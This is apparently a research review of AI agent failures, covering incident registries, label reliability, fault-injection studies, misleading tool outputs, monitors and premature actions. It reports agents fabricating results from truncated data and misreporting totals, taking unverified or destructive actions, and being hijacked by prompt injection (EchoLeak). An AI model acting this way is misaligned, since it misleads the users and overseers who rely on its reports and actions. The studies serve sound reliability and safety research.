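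Zhong, Liao and colleagues (*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 2026) examined 290 public reports of coding agents that damaged or leaked files, or could have done so. They found causes in the model in 168 reports, in the harness in 218 and in the user's handling of approvals in 105. Many reports had more than one cause. For example, a model may choose the wrong command, the harness's filter may miss it, and the user may have switched off approval prompts after seeing hundreds of them. In one case, an agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home directory instead, because the shell treats that character as shorthand for the directory.

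Some reports describe attacks that could work, rather than harm that happened. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) separates realised harm, in which a real party suffered a consequence, from demonstrated capability. Of its 336 records in which a generative AI system acted, 81 involved realised harm. Ezell and colleagues' case study of an incident is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an email with hidden instructions extract private data. Kumar and colleagues class EchoLeak as demonstrated capability because nobody had documented harm to a customer.

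Microsoft's AI Red Team, which tests AI systems by attacking them, started from possible failures rather than past ones in its *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* (April 2025). The team used failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method for working out how a system could fail and what would follow. The analysis covered existing and envisaged systems, so it could include failures nobody had yet seen, but it provides no sample for counting failures. *AI Agents Fail in Novel Ways, Put Businesses at Risk* (2025) reported at least ten broad new classes of failure, including an attacker's agent impersonating a legitimate one. After a year of attacking real systems, the team added seven more modes, including compromised software suppliers and hijacked goals, according to Feedbagel's *Microsoft AI Red Team updates agentic AI failure taxonomy*.

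### How reliable are the labels?

The evidence for reliability varies considerably between the schemes.

| Scheme | Material | Classes | How labels were assigned and checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ezell and colleagues | Published examples | 11 groups of factors | No coded sample |
| Soni | 1,000 tasks, 19 models | Four tool-use failures | Majority vote of a fixed set of rules and two language-model judges |
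| MAST | 1,642 runs of agent teams | 14 modes | A language model labelled the runs |
| Microsoft | Expert analysis | Safety and security failure modes | No coded sample |
| Wang and colleagues | 695 incidents | 12 modes, two levels of autonomy | Two authors both coded 139 incidents; kappa 0.74–0.93 for modes, 0.95 for autonomy |
| Kumar and colleagues | 487 records | Harm, cause, route to disclosure and other fields | One curator, then a second reviewer who could see the labels |
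| Zhong and colleagues | 290 reports | Causes in model, harness and user | Authors analysed 100, an agent labelled all 290, authors reviewed its output |

Kappa measures how far two coders agree beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. It matters most for rare labels. Wang and colleagues gave the label "no timely intervention" to 60 incidents, or 8.6%. Two coders who each gave it to a random 8.6% would still agree on 84% of incidents, because neither would apply it to most of them. For a label this rare, a kappa of 0.74 means agreement on about 96% of incidents. In a sample of 139, each coder would apply the label to about 12 incidents, and nine of those would be the same.

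That is good agreement, but the two coders had helped to write the definitions and had revised them over more than sixteen rounds, so newcomers would probably agree less. The coders also worked from the same published sources, so they could agree on a label and both be wrong about what happened. They probably agreed more because they defined the modes by observable events, such as whether a user's command to stop had worked, rather than by what an agent had intended. The four cognitive errors in Ezell and colleagues' scheme often require judgements about intent, and there is no comparable test of agreement on them.

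The choice of judge can matter even when the whole run is available. In Soni's test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had a clean rate of 68.9% under the fixed rules and 76.5% by majority vote. That difference is larger than the gap between third and twelfth place in the ranking. The rules sometimes missed correct answers that a model had paraphrased, but the two language-model judges also differed by about six points on average.

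Kumar and colleagues did not report an agreement figure because their second reviewer had seen the first person's labels. Such a review can catch mistakes, but it can't show whether two people would choose the same labels independently.

### Which classes can serve prediction?

A failure class helps with prediction only if someone can recognise it before the failure. Albayaydh and colleagues contrast two schemes that could describe the same bad tool call. ToolScan classifies it by the fault in the call, such as a wrong value or an invented function name, while NoisyToolBench classifies it by what was unclear or missing in the user's request. A shop could check every incoming request for a missing order number, but it can check for an invented one only after the agent has made it up.

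The contextual factors described by Ezell and colleagues are especially useful for predicting failures because they are visible before a run starts. They include outdated records, conflicting instructions and an access token with excessive permissions. System factors are also visible beforehand, at least to developers, and can help to compare agents. "Misinterpretation of information", one of the cognitive errors, can't be used as a predictor because it describes the failure being predicted.

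Zhong and colleagues give an example of both types within one category. In 56 of their reports, the agent didn't follow an explicit instruction. In some of these, the instruction was still in the prompt and the agent ignored it. In others, the harness had dropped the instruction when it shortened a long conversation to save space, which they call eviction. A monitor can detect an eviction as it happens and put the instruction back, but it can't detect that an agent is going to ignore an instruction before the agent does so.

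A label can separate failed runs from successful ones and still come too late to predict failure. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to its own agents' runs and found incorrect verification in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones for Gemini 3 Flash. For two other models, the figures were 83% versus 43% and 94% versus 50%. The paper calls such failures strongly predictive. As a predictor, the label would have an AUC between 0.70 and 0.76, but an annotator can assign it only after the agent has checked its work incorrectly. An annotator who knows that a run failed may also be more likely to find fault with its checks.

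*Coordination as an Architectural Layer* suggests that some MAST modes might be predictable from a team's design, based on case studies of agents that estimated probabilities together. Agents that criticised one another's answers abandoned a correct minority view, while agents working in sequence passed on a confident estimate without checking the evidence behind it. In a third case, agents seeking consensus settled near the midpoint, which didn't fit any single MAST mode cleanly. These few illustrative cases can't establish how often such links hold.

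Error labels are still needed to define what a prediction is about. For example, autonomy is a setting that the deployer chooses, and "no timely intervention" is a form of failure. In the data from Wang and colleagues, that form appears in 54 of the 242 high-autonomy incidents (22%) and 6 of the 453 low-autonomy ones (1.3%). Part of this difference follows from the definitions, since a user who takes part at every step has more chances to intervene. The high-autonomy incidents are also mostly more recent. Even without those problems, the figures would describe only the form of reported failures and wouldn't measure how often either setting leads to failure.

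### Why incident collections give no failure rates

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of runs. Incident collections include only some of the failures, and they don't show the total number of runs because people don't report successful ones.

Zhong and colleagues found that users had let the agent act without approval in 80 of 290 reports, but this count can't show whether approval prompts reduce failures without the share of all sessions that run without approval. Suppose, for simplicity, that the other 210 reports all came from sessions with approval prompts, and that users are equally likely to report a problem when one occurs in either kind of session. If 10% of all sessions run without approval, those sessions produce reports at 3.4 times the rate of the others, which makes approval prompts look protective. If half of all sessions do, their rate is only 0.38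 times as high, which makes the prompts look harmful. Likewise, the study includes 97 reports about Claude Code and 32 about Gemini, but these counts can't show which is safer without the number of sessions for each.

The count of incidents is also incomplete. Wang and colleagues checked a random 280 of the 2,775 repository records their searches hadn't retrieved and found 23 relevant incidents. That rate suggests they missed about 230, compared with the 695 they included. The two repositories also overlap little. One has 20 incidents with "agent" in the title and the other has 16, but only six appear in both. Neither repository can include a failure that no one noticed or made public.

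Selective reporting can also create patterns that look like effects of context. In the 336 records that Kumar and colleagues analysed most closely, 8% of those about assistants involved realised harm, compared with 54% of those about fully autonomous systems. But most of the assistant records came from researchers who had found a flaw and disclosed it before anyone was harmed, while many of the records about autonomous systems came from attacks and accidents that had already happened. When Kumar and colleagues recalculated the shares for their full catalogue as if every level of autonomy had the same mix of sources, they got 42% for assistants and 45% for fully autonomous systems. Some of the groups are too small for a precise adjustment, but the original contrast clearly depends on how the cases became public.

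A single prolific source can have a similar effect. One security research site supplied 75 of the 336 records, none of which involved realised harm, and leaving it out raises the overall share of records with realised harm from 24% to 31%. Kumar and colleagues, whose employer sells agent-security products, say that their registry can't be used to estimate failure rates or to judge whether a safeguard works.

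They do recommend the registry for finding gaps in tests. It contains 92 failures that involved no attacker, such as destructive commands that an agent ran unprompted, whereas all 1,054 cases in InjecAgent, a security benchmark, depend on an attacker's planted instructions. But the records lack much of the context an analyst would want to compare when predicting failures. The sources for 390 of the 487 records don't include how safeguards performed, and the field for the agent's access to tools is "unknown" in all 487.

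## Do misleading tool outputs predict failure?

Tools can mislead an agent without reporting an error. A query may return only half of a table, or a cached page may show last week's price. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of the scientific tool library ToolUniverse, describes another kind of misleading output, results that are missing a qualifier such as which organism a finding applies to. Most misleading outputs are accidental, but an outsider can also attack an agent by planting false information, perhaps with instructions attached.

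Logs of real deployments rarely record which outputs were misleading, so most of the evidence comes from fault injection, in which an experimenter deliberately makes a tool fail or return bad data.

### Four agents and nine faults

Kaynar and colleagues ran their agents on a real file system with real permissions, small databases, a local web server and a restricted command line. Each of the 30 tasks takes two to seven tool calls, has a known answer, and offers a second way to reach it. In each task, the researchers chose one tool call and tested every type of fault that suited the tool. Timeouts, network errors and locked databases cleared half the time when the agent tried again. The other six faults persisted, so the agent had to find another way or report that it couldn't get the result. Each agent attempted every combination of task and fault three times, for a total of 525 runs with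 a fault.

The most damaging fault cut a tool's result short but left it looking complete. In one run, the agent received half of the rows in a revenue file, added them up, and reported a total of $32,000 "across all rows", when the correct total was $48,750.

| Fault | Fabrication | Correct | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated data | 38.3% | 39.5% | 22.2% |
| Malformed output | 16.4% | 55.6% | 28.1% |
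| Permission denied | 15.3% | 6.6% | 78.1% |
| Timeout | 14.7% | 60.0% | 25.3% |
| Network error | 13.9% | 58.3% | 27.8% |
| Login required | 13.2% | 33.3% | 53.4% |
| Script exits with an error | 11.1% | 55.6% | 33.3% |
| File not found | 11.1% | 58.6% | 30.3% |
| Database locked | 6.1% | 55.3% | 38.6% |

The fabrication rate was 38.3% for truncated data and between 6% and 16% for each of the other eight faults. The 38.3% is probably too low, because in 101 of the 324 truncation runs the agent never received truncated data. In 17 of those the agent never made the targeted call, and in the other 84 the call returned something that the fault couldn't degrade, such as a single row. If none of the 101 ended in fabrication, the rate among the remaining runs was 56%.

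The labels in the table are more reliable than most labels of agent behaviour. Kaynar and colleagues first had two language models sort 216 runs by what happened during the run, using categories such as "retry loop" and "drift from the goal". The two judges agreed on 67% of runs (kappa 0.58). Agreement rose to 94% (kappa 0.91) when the judges labelled only the outcome, comparing each final answer with the known right answer and choosing between correct, fabricated and honest failure. However, all the judges were Claude models, so they could make the same mistakes.

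### How truncated data becomes a false answer

Kaynar and colleagues propose that fabrication happens through what they call silent ingestion, in which the agent accepts bad data when it first sees it, without retrying or flagging a problem, and bases its answer on that data. This is nearly the opposite of what one might expect, which is that the agent retries a broken tool, fills its prompt with error messages, and finally makes something up.

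The first piece of evidence comes from retry counts on persistent faults. Of the 1,322 runs in which the agent retried a visibly failing call no more than once, 20.7% ended in fabrication. Of the 129 runs with three or more retries, 7.0% ended in fabrication and 82.2% in honest failure.

The lower fabrication rate in runs with more retries doesn't show that retrying protects an agent, because retries mostly occur when the tool gives an error message. Truncated results have a high fabrication rate but never visibly fail, so every run with one falls into the low-retry group and raises that group's rate. Among runs where the tool refused access outright, fabrication stayed between 11% and 15% however often the agent retried.

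A second count avoids the problem by counting repeats of the faulty call. Tool output was truncated or malformed in 609 runs. In 554 of these, the agent repeated the call at most once, and 27.8% of those 554 runs ended in fabrication. The remaining 55 runs are too few to show whether repeating the call more often helps.

The strongest evidence comes from the test that varied only the content the tool returned. The same call in the same task returned truncated data, a valid but empty result, or a denial.

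| Payload | Fabrication | Correct | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated data | 35.2% | 42.0% | 22.8% |
| Empty result | 19.8% | 55.6% | 24.7% |
| Denial | 16.0% | 60.5% | 23.5% |

The content of a tool output affects how often agents fabricate, but the size of the effect depends on the agent. For DeepSeek-V4, fabrication fell from 25% with truncated data to 0% with a denial, while for the small and old Llama-3.1-8B it fell only from 37% to 33%.

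The last column barely changes, which complicates the idea that denials lead to honest failure. In this test, a denial mostly turned fabrications into correct answers, presumably because the agent looked for another route. The 78.1% rate of honest failure after a permission error is probably due in large part to agents having almost no way around the locked file. When the researchers let agents change the file's permissions, DeepSeek's share of correct answers on those tasks rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. To predict honest failure, a deployer therefore has to know whether the agent has an alternative as well as what the error message looks like.

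*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) found a similar pattern with different tasks and mostly different models. Agents treated a tool result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when it contained an explicit error, and in 58.8% when it contained a plausible wrong value, such as a number off by 20% to 60%. They did the same in 26.8% of trials where the call had worked normally, so the wrong value raised the rate by only 32 percentage points.

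But the wrong value hardly changed what the agents did to their environment. Kraishan compared the final state of each faulted run with that of a normal run of the same model on the same task. The states matched in 60.4% of trials with a wrong value, while two normal runs matched each other in 63.3%. Kraishan attributes this to agents only reading the wrong value, which changes what they report but not the environment. Each fault also occurred just once, so later calls could correct it. Misleading outputs could therefore seem almost harmless in a test that scores only final states, but Kaynar and colleagues graded answers and found that such outputs were the main source of fabrication.

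### What a monitor can catch

Kaynar and colleagues also tried to reduce fabrication by adding a monitor, a second, stronger model that watches a run after an error appears and can redirect the agent. Before the agent submits its answer, code checks whether the main figures appear in any tool output and recalculates simple totals. If a check fails, the agent gets one chance to revise. The monitor raised the share of faulted runs with correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% and lowered fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8%.

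The monitor helped much less with truncated data, where fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. In 224 of the 324 runs it never acted, because no error appeared. The checks on the final answer could not help much either, because the agent had correctly summed the rows it received. To catch the mistake, a monitor would need information from elsewhere, such as how many rows the file should have.

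A prompt instruction never to invent values also reduced fabrication after permission errors (from 15% to 6%) but not after truncation (from 38% to 40%). Kraishan added a line asking agents to check every result, but it did not measurably change how often they flagged a wrong one. Written reasoning seems to help more. When Kaynar and colleagues made the agents act without it, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6% overall and from 38% to 52% on truncated data, while the share of correct answers stayed the same.

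### From failure rates to single runs

The type of fault explains only about 6% of the variance in fabrication, though this is 1.6 times as much as the choice of model explains. Knowing the fault therefore improves forecasts for single runs only slightly. If a fabrication counts as 1 and anything else as 0, forecasting the overall fabrication rate of 17.3% for every run gives a mean squared error of 0.173 × 0.827, or 0.143. Knowing the fault in each run can reduce the error to 0.134, and also knowing which agent is running can reduce it to about 0.129.

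No fault makes fabrication more likely than not, even when results are pooled across these rather weak agents. A forecaster who knew only the fault and had to predict whether each run would contain a fabrication would therefore always predict no, and miss all 363 or so fabrications. Flagging every run with truncated data, 15% of the total, would work better. It would catch about a third of the fabrications, but six in ten flags would be false alarms.

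The same knowledge is far more useful for predicting the rate of fabrication. In 1,000 runs like these, one would expect about 380 fabrications if the data are truncated and about 60 if the database is locked.

### When a tool is worse than no tool

*Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent with a broken tool would do better without it, which comparing a working tool with a broken one doesn't show. The agents answered questions by searching a small collection of Wikipedia pages, with up to eight steps per question. Only the search results changed, while the prompt, available actions and model settings stayed the same. The search returned the right pages (clean), unrelated paragraphs from other pages supplied with the question (shuffled), or no evidence, which left the agent to rely on what the model already knew.

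HotpotQA is a set of questions that need facts from more than one page. Its F1 score measures the word overlap between the agent's answer and the right one, with 100 as a perfect match. In FEVER, the agent judges whether a claim is true. The last row is a small trial with school mathematics problems and a calculator.

| Task and model | Clean | No feedback | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B (F1) | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
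| HotpotQA, Llama-3.1-8B (F1) | 39.1 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4o (F1) | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| FEVER, Qwen2.5-7B (% correct) | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
| Calculator, Qwen2.5-7B (% correct) | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 |

In every row, scores are lower with the misleading tool than with no tool. Better search doesn't change this. When Qwen had a search tool that always found the right pages in the clean condition, its clean score rose to 54.9, but its shuffled score stayed at 4.8. When the tool returned wrong pages on a related topic, a more realistic error than unrelated paragraphs, the score was 9.5.

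Some of the shuffled runs probably failed for a reason other than the over-trust that Zhang and colleagues describe. GPT-4o used an average of 7.81 of its eight steps, which suggests that it often kept searching until it ran out of steps. Qwen scored far below chance on FEVER, which has at most three possible verdicts, so many runs may have ended with no verdict or with "not enough information". Kaynar and colleagues would count such runs as honest failures. The calculator trial is clearer evidence of over-trust. The calculator's answers were off by about 10%, and the model solved 52% of the problems without it but only 14% with it.

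How much a misleading tool can lower a model's score depends on how well the model does without the tool. Llama-3.1-8B scored 2.9 on HotpotQA without evidence, so its score could drop by at most 2.9 points, while GPT-4o's dropped by about 50.

The same dependence limits how much rejecting bad results can help. Zhang and colleagues tried a filter that ran every search twice and discarded the result if the two versions disagreed. With 70% of results corrupted, it raised Qwen's score by 5.9 points but lowered Llama's by 4.8. Qwen's success rate rose by 50 points on the 60 questions it could answer without evidence and fell by about 5 points on the other 240. The test also favored the filter, because the corruption varied from one search to the next. The filter would miss errors that repeat, such as those from a database that is a day out of date.

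### Recovery and the first step

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether an agent can recover from a wrong first search result. The first search returned a wrong page on a related topic, and every later search worked normally. Qwen scored 39.1, compared with 22.3 without evidence, and was 5.7 points below its score in the clean condition. A single misleading output therefore removed about a quarter of the benefit of having the tool. When the misleading outputs were persistent, Qwen scored lower than it did without evidence.

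A misleading source therefore matters more for prediction than a misleading result, and a deployer can often identify one in advance. For example, a service that never returns more than 100 rows will truncate any list longer than that, and its documentation probably mentions the limit.

The researchers then asked whether they could predict from the first search that a run would fail. They trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. It used only features available after the first search: how many words the question, the query and the returned page had in common, how long each text was, and how often the agent used words such as "maybe". They tested it on questions it hadn't seen, so that memorising questions couldn't improve its score.

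| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| AUC with clean, shuffled and related wrong pages | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| AUC with clean and related wrong pages only | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| AUC when only the first result was wrong | 0.516 | not reported |

The first two rows mix runs that had a good search tool with runs that had a bad one, so the predictor can do well just by detecting which tool a run had. If Qwen's F1 scores roughly match its success rates, a predictor that used only this distinction would have an AUC of about 0.78 for the first row and 0.72 for the second, barely below the measured values.

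The third row fits this explanation. Every run in that row began with a wrong page, so the condition no longer distinguished one run from another, and the AUC dropped to almost exactly chance. Zhang and colleagues instead attribute the drop to later good results, which changed the outcomes. Both explanations may be right. Measuring the AUC within the runs that had only related wrong pages would help separate the two.

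A predictor that detects a bad search tool after one step would still be useful to someone running an agent, because it could warn that the page doesn't match the query before the agent acts on it. But it wouldn't help much in predicting which runs will succeed despite the bad page. One of the predictor's features was how much uncertainty the agent expressed at the first step. Surprisingly, runs with more expressed uncertainty failed more often. The agents could sound doubtful and still follow the wrong evidence.

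### Stale and false claims in working environments

Question-answering tasks are very different from running a company's servers. In *When Agents Overtrust Environmental Evidence*, Sheng, Wang and Zhou (2026) tested agents on 11 kinds of operational decision, using a benchmark called EnvTrustBench. In one, the agent has to decide whether to replace a service's password. According to one source, the password has expired and needs immediate replacement, but the status page, approval records and company policy all indicate that it should stay. The agent can read all of these sources, and it fails if it acts on the false claim.

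Agents failed in 3,206 of 3,850 runs, or 83.3%. Sheng and colleagues call the cases stress tests and warn against reading the results as failure rates in real deployments. They built five cases for each kind of decision and used the results of earlier runs to design the next case, which may have made the later ones harder. Every run also contained a misleading claim, so there is no matched control to show how many runs would have failed without one.

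The differences between agents are more informative. The table gives failure rates for four of the decisions and the average over all 11.

| Decision | Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code | GPT-5.5 in Codex | Qwen3.6-Plus in Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply a database migration? | 0% | 100% | 92% |
| Replace a password? | 4% | 100% | 76% |
| Which fix for a failed build? | 92% | 56% | 16% |
| Which login component? | 100% | 100% | 8% |
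| Average of all 11 | 55.3% | 88.7% | 67.3% |

Each figure for a single decision comes from 25 runs of only five cases, but differences this large are hard to attribute to chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most reliable model on average but chose the wrong login component every time, while Qwen almost always chose the right one. Neither the model nor the decision predicts failure well on its own. Smaller differences are weaker evidence. EnvTrustBench's public leaderboard, *Evaluating LLM Agents' Evidence-Grounding Robustness at Scale*, gives the same overall total as the paper, but its figures for some combinations of model and harness differ by up to 4.7 points.

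Sheng and colleagues examined one database case that Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed in all five attempts. A downloaded script supposedly contained the current instructions, and running it would have overwritten the agent's decision with an order to go ahead. The agent read the script without running it, compared its claims with the approval records, and kept to a trial run.

Harnesses offer little help with this kind of checking. The four open-source harnesses in the study could all block a risky command or ask for approval, but none could force an agent to confirm a claim before relying on it.

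### Do stronger models escape the effect?

The models in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues all date from 2024, as do two of the four that Kaynar and colleagues tested. Newer models do better in some ways. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in only 5.5% of faulted runs, compared with 25.9% for Llama-3.1-8B, but it still fabricated in 27.2% of its runs with truncated data. General ability is a poor guide to how an agent will fail. Claude Haiku 4.5 got nearly as many correct answers as DeepSeek, 62.9% against 67.6%, yet fabricated in 19.0% of runs.

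*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested even newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on simulated airline and shop requests. It introduced a fault into a task only if the agent had already completed that task without one, so lack of basic ability can't explain the results. In one fault, the tool gave a false return date for a booking, earlier than the outbound date shown in the same output. All five models relied on the false date in all 149 runs.

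Results varied more with a second fault, in which the tool reported that it had changed a booking but had left it as it was. GPT-5.6 Terra accepted the false report in all 25 of its runs, and DeepSeek-V4 Pro did so in all 30. GPT-5.6 Luna reread the booking before relying on the report in all 29 of its runs and accepted the false report in only one. Luna and Terra are OpenAI models of the same generation, so the difference between them seems to come more from a habit of checking than from capability.

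Larger models can be easier to mislead. In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) gave four sizes of the Qwen3 model a current record, such as a calendar entry for Room B, and an outdated note that named Room A. When the note looked old, the smallest model followed it 19% of the time and the three larger ones almost never did. When they made the note look newer and more convincing, the smallest model followed it 63% of the time and the largest followed it every time. The larger models could read the dates correctly in tests. Preferring the newer source is a sensible rule, but it made them vulnerable to a false date. A company could cause the same error by accident if its nightly copy stamps old records with the time of copying.

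The largest model in that study has only 8 billion parameters, and all the information was in a fixed prompt, so the result may not carry over to large agents that can look things up. But the result does show why failure rates under misleading outputs won't necessarily fall steadily as models improve, since the effect depends on which cue is misleading and whether the model has learned to use it.

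Evidence about models trained to reason at length before acting is mixed. Kraishan compared three of them with ordinary models from the same families. The reasoning models flagged faulty results 9.3 percentage points less often and changed their next action 10.4 points more often, but recovered about equally often. These results don't necessarily contradict Kaynar and colleagues' finding that agents fabricate more without written reasoning, because the two studies measured different things. Kaynar and colleagues compared the same models with and without written reasoning and graded their answers, while Kraishan compared separately trained models and counted only the problems they mentioned. A model that detected a fault and worked around it without mentioning it would have counted as missing it.

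Agents often fail even when they have the right information. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined failed runs and found that in 68 of them (72%), the agent had received evidence contradicting its error before the error's effects showed. The agent acted on that evidence in only seven of these runs, never mentioned it in 41, and acknowledged the contradiction but carried on in 19. Since the sample includes only failed runs, it leaves out any in which the agent used such evidence to recover, so the true recovery rate must be higher.

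He and colleagues also changed how likely agents were to check. In the test with the false report of success, they removed an interface cue that had led agents to reread the booking. Agents then reread it at some point in 18 of 115 runs, down from 61, and never before relying on the report. They accepted the false report in all 115 runs, up from 76, including the runs with GPT-5.6 Luna, which had checked reliably when the cue was present.

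## Do agents hold back when a fact they need is missing?

Besides being misled by a tool output, an agent can lack a fact it needs, such as whether a charge is refundable, because it never looked it up or because the record doesn't exist. It can then look further, ask somebody, stop, or issue the refund anyway. If the refund happens to be due, probably nobody will notice that the agent didn't check.

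### A ledger of established facts

Lin and colleagues designed their benchmark, SafeActBench, to detect actions of this last kind. In its duplicate-charge example, before the agent pays the refund, it must have seen that the second charge is a duplicate, that the charge is still eligible for a refund, and what the amount was. The scoring program keeps an Evidence Ledger, which records the tool call that returned each fact and the charge, person or document the fact describes, so a lookup of the wrong charge doesn't count. The agent must then notify the customer, and if the notification needs the refund's identifier, it must use the one this refund returned.

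To score the agent, the program compares the ledger with a list of requirements that the agent can't see. The scoring doesn't use a language model. Human reviewers checked 300 of the agents' actions and disagreed with the program on five.

The benchmark covers five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model ran in the harness associated with it, such as Claude Code, and in a shared harness called Inspect. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates among the ten model-harness pairs.

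| Kind of case | Cases | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static judgement | 86 | Correctly allowing, blocking or deferring a proposed action | 78–98% |
| No action | 175 | Completing the investigation, then not acting | 34–73% |
| One action | 131 | Establishing every required fact, then taking the right action | 31–61% |
| Chain of actions | 132 | The same for each action, using earlier results | 12–65% |
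| Branching actions | 132 | The same, in any order that respects the dependencies | 34–66% |

The scoring is strict. In one case, a customer wanted a backdated refund, but no proof of cancellation existed. Claude made both required lookups and issued no refund, but it failed because it reported "block" when the right answer was "defer".

### Judging an action and carrying it out

Eight of the ten pairs judged more than 90% of the proposed actions correctly, but none succeeded in more than 61.1% of the single-action cases. Those results come from different cases, so Lin and colleagues also tested three of the pairs on the same 100 single-action cases in both forms. The three pairs judged 95% to 99% of the cases correctly when they were given the evidence and a proposed action, but succeeded in 28% to 52% when they had to find the evidence and construct the action themselves.

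The gap shrank considerably in another control, which gave the agents a proposed action in both forms. One third of the actions were valid, one third had a wrong detail and one third lacked a decisive record. Static judgement was only about 5 points better for Claude in Claude Code and GPT in Codex. For GLM-5.2 in Inspect it was 10 points worse, partly because 23 of its 99 static answers had an invalid format. This control scored only the decision, so an agent could pass it without finishing the investigation. Agents seem fairly good at recognising a sound refund that someone else proposes, and much worse at establishing all the facts and putting the refund together themselves.

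In single-action cases, agents go wrong mostly by acting before the evidence is complete. Among runs in which the agent acted, nine of the ten model-harness pairs made between 37% and 50% of their first attempts too early. GLM-5.2 in its own harness, ZCode, did so 67% of the time. Once the evidence was complete, nine of the ten pairs acted correctly at least 93% of the time. The exception was DeepSeek-V4 in Inspect, at 83%.

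An agent that acts prematurely may still have made most of the required lookups. A single-action case requires six or seven on average, and missing one is enough to count as premature. If an agent made each of six lookups 92% of the time, independently, it would complete all six in 61% of runs. A mild tendency to skip lookups can therefore produce a rate near the bottom of the range. Agents may also complete the evidence mostly in the easier cases, so forcing them to complete it in every case wouldn't necessarily lead to the same 93% success.

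Lin and colleagues tested software that automatically collects evidence before an agent submits a plan for several actions. On chains of actions, it raised the success rate of GLM-5.2 in ZCode from 12.1% to 58.0%, while Claude in Claude Code stayed at about 60%. A second version let the agent choose what to look up. Across the four interactive kinds of case, it raised Qwen3.8's success rate by 11.6 points but lowered Claude's by 9.1, so telling an agent to organise its evidence does not help every agent.

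### When the record isn't there

Lin and colleagues tested whether agents still act when a record they need is unavailable, which is a different problem from skipping an available lookup. They took 43 single-action cases and made one decisive record unavailable in each. They tested three models in their own harnesses, then varied what else the agent was told or shown. The table counts the cases in which the agent acted, out of 43 unless noted otherwise.

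| Condition | DeepSeek-V4 | GLM-5.2 | Qwen3.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record available | 41 of 42 | 36 | 42 |
| Record withheld | 23 | 20 | 23 |
| Withheld, with the relevant tool responses presented to the agent | 18 | 14 | 13 |
| Withheld, and the requester says someone has checked the record | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| Withheld, and the task is marked urgent | 18 | 18 | 23 of 42 |
| Withheld, with a warning that missing evidence doesn't imply safety | 21 | 20 | 21 |

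Withholding the record made the agents 37 to 45 percentage points less likely to act, but they still acted in 66 of 129 runs. In 65 of those 66 runs, they called the affected tool at some point, and they called it more often on average than when the record was available. They did search harder, but the call counts don't show whether an agent had noticed that the record was missing before it acted.

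A deployer who knew that such a record was missing could therefore expect an unsupported action in about half of similar runs, but could do no better than chance at predicting whether a particular run would include one.

Surprisingly, agents acted less often when the requester said that the missing record had been checked and found satisfactory, with action falling to between 14% and 23% of cases. Lin and colleagues conclude that agents respond more to a conflicting claim than to absent evidence alone. The claim may have had this effect because, unlike the general warning, it pointed to the particular record. Agents may also have found it suspicious, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

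Neither urgency nor the general warning had a clear effect. Time pressure has one of the largest multipliers in HEART, but here the only time pressure was the word "urgent" in the request. With 43 cases per model, the test could also have missed a moderate effect. DeepSeek acted in five fewer cases under urgency, but even that difference was compatible with no effect.

In 22 of the 43 cases, the researchers also tried keeping the record but changing it so that it ruled out the action. This reduced how often agents acted by 55 to 70 points. Because the other cases weren't tested this way, the figures don't establish that agents hold back more when a record contradicts the action than when the record is missing.

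### The harness changes how an agent fails

The same 570 interactive cases allow a comparison of the two harnesses with the model held fixed.

| Model | Own harness | Inspect | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 62.6% | 58.4% | +4.2 (−0.7 to +9.1) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.7% | 56.0% | +4.7 (0.0 to +9.5) |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 57.9% | 53.5% | +4.4 (+1.1 to +7.9) |
| Qwen3.8 | 62.1% | 59.3% | +2.8 (−1.2 to +6.8) |
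| GLM-5.2 | 28.6% | 35.4% | −6.8 (−11.2 to −2.5) |

Four models did better in their makers' own harnesses and GLM-5.2 did worse, in each of three repetitions. Only DeepSeek's and GLM's differences have intervals that exclude zero. GLM also completed fewer investigations in ZCode (29.8%) than in Inspect (38.8%), which fits its lower score. DeepSeek's investigation rates were almost equal, so something else must explain its difference. A deployer can't assume from the other four models' results that the maker's own harness will help.

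The two harnesses also gave different results on many individual cases, which the averages don't show. Qwen solved 75 cases only in its own harness and 59 only in Inspect, counting a case as solved if at least two of three runs succeeded.

In single-action cases, GLM failed about equally often in both harnesses (68% of runs in ZCode and 69% in Inspect), but in very different ways. In ZCode, nearly all the failures were premature actions (66% of runs). In Inspect, the agent acted prematurely in 29% of runs and took no action at all in another 37%. A shop using GLM in ZCode would pay refunds it hadn't verified, while one using it in Inspect would leave many customers waiting for money they were owed.

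### Acting and stopping on paired tasks

An agent that never acts would look perfectly cautious in a test where every task was missing a fact. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by pairing tasks. The agent should act in one version and should refuse or ask in the other, which differs by a single change to the request, the tools or the environment. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so always acting and always refusing both score zero, and choosing at random has an expected score of at most 25%.

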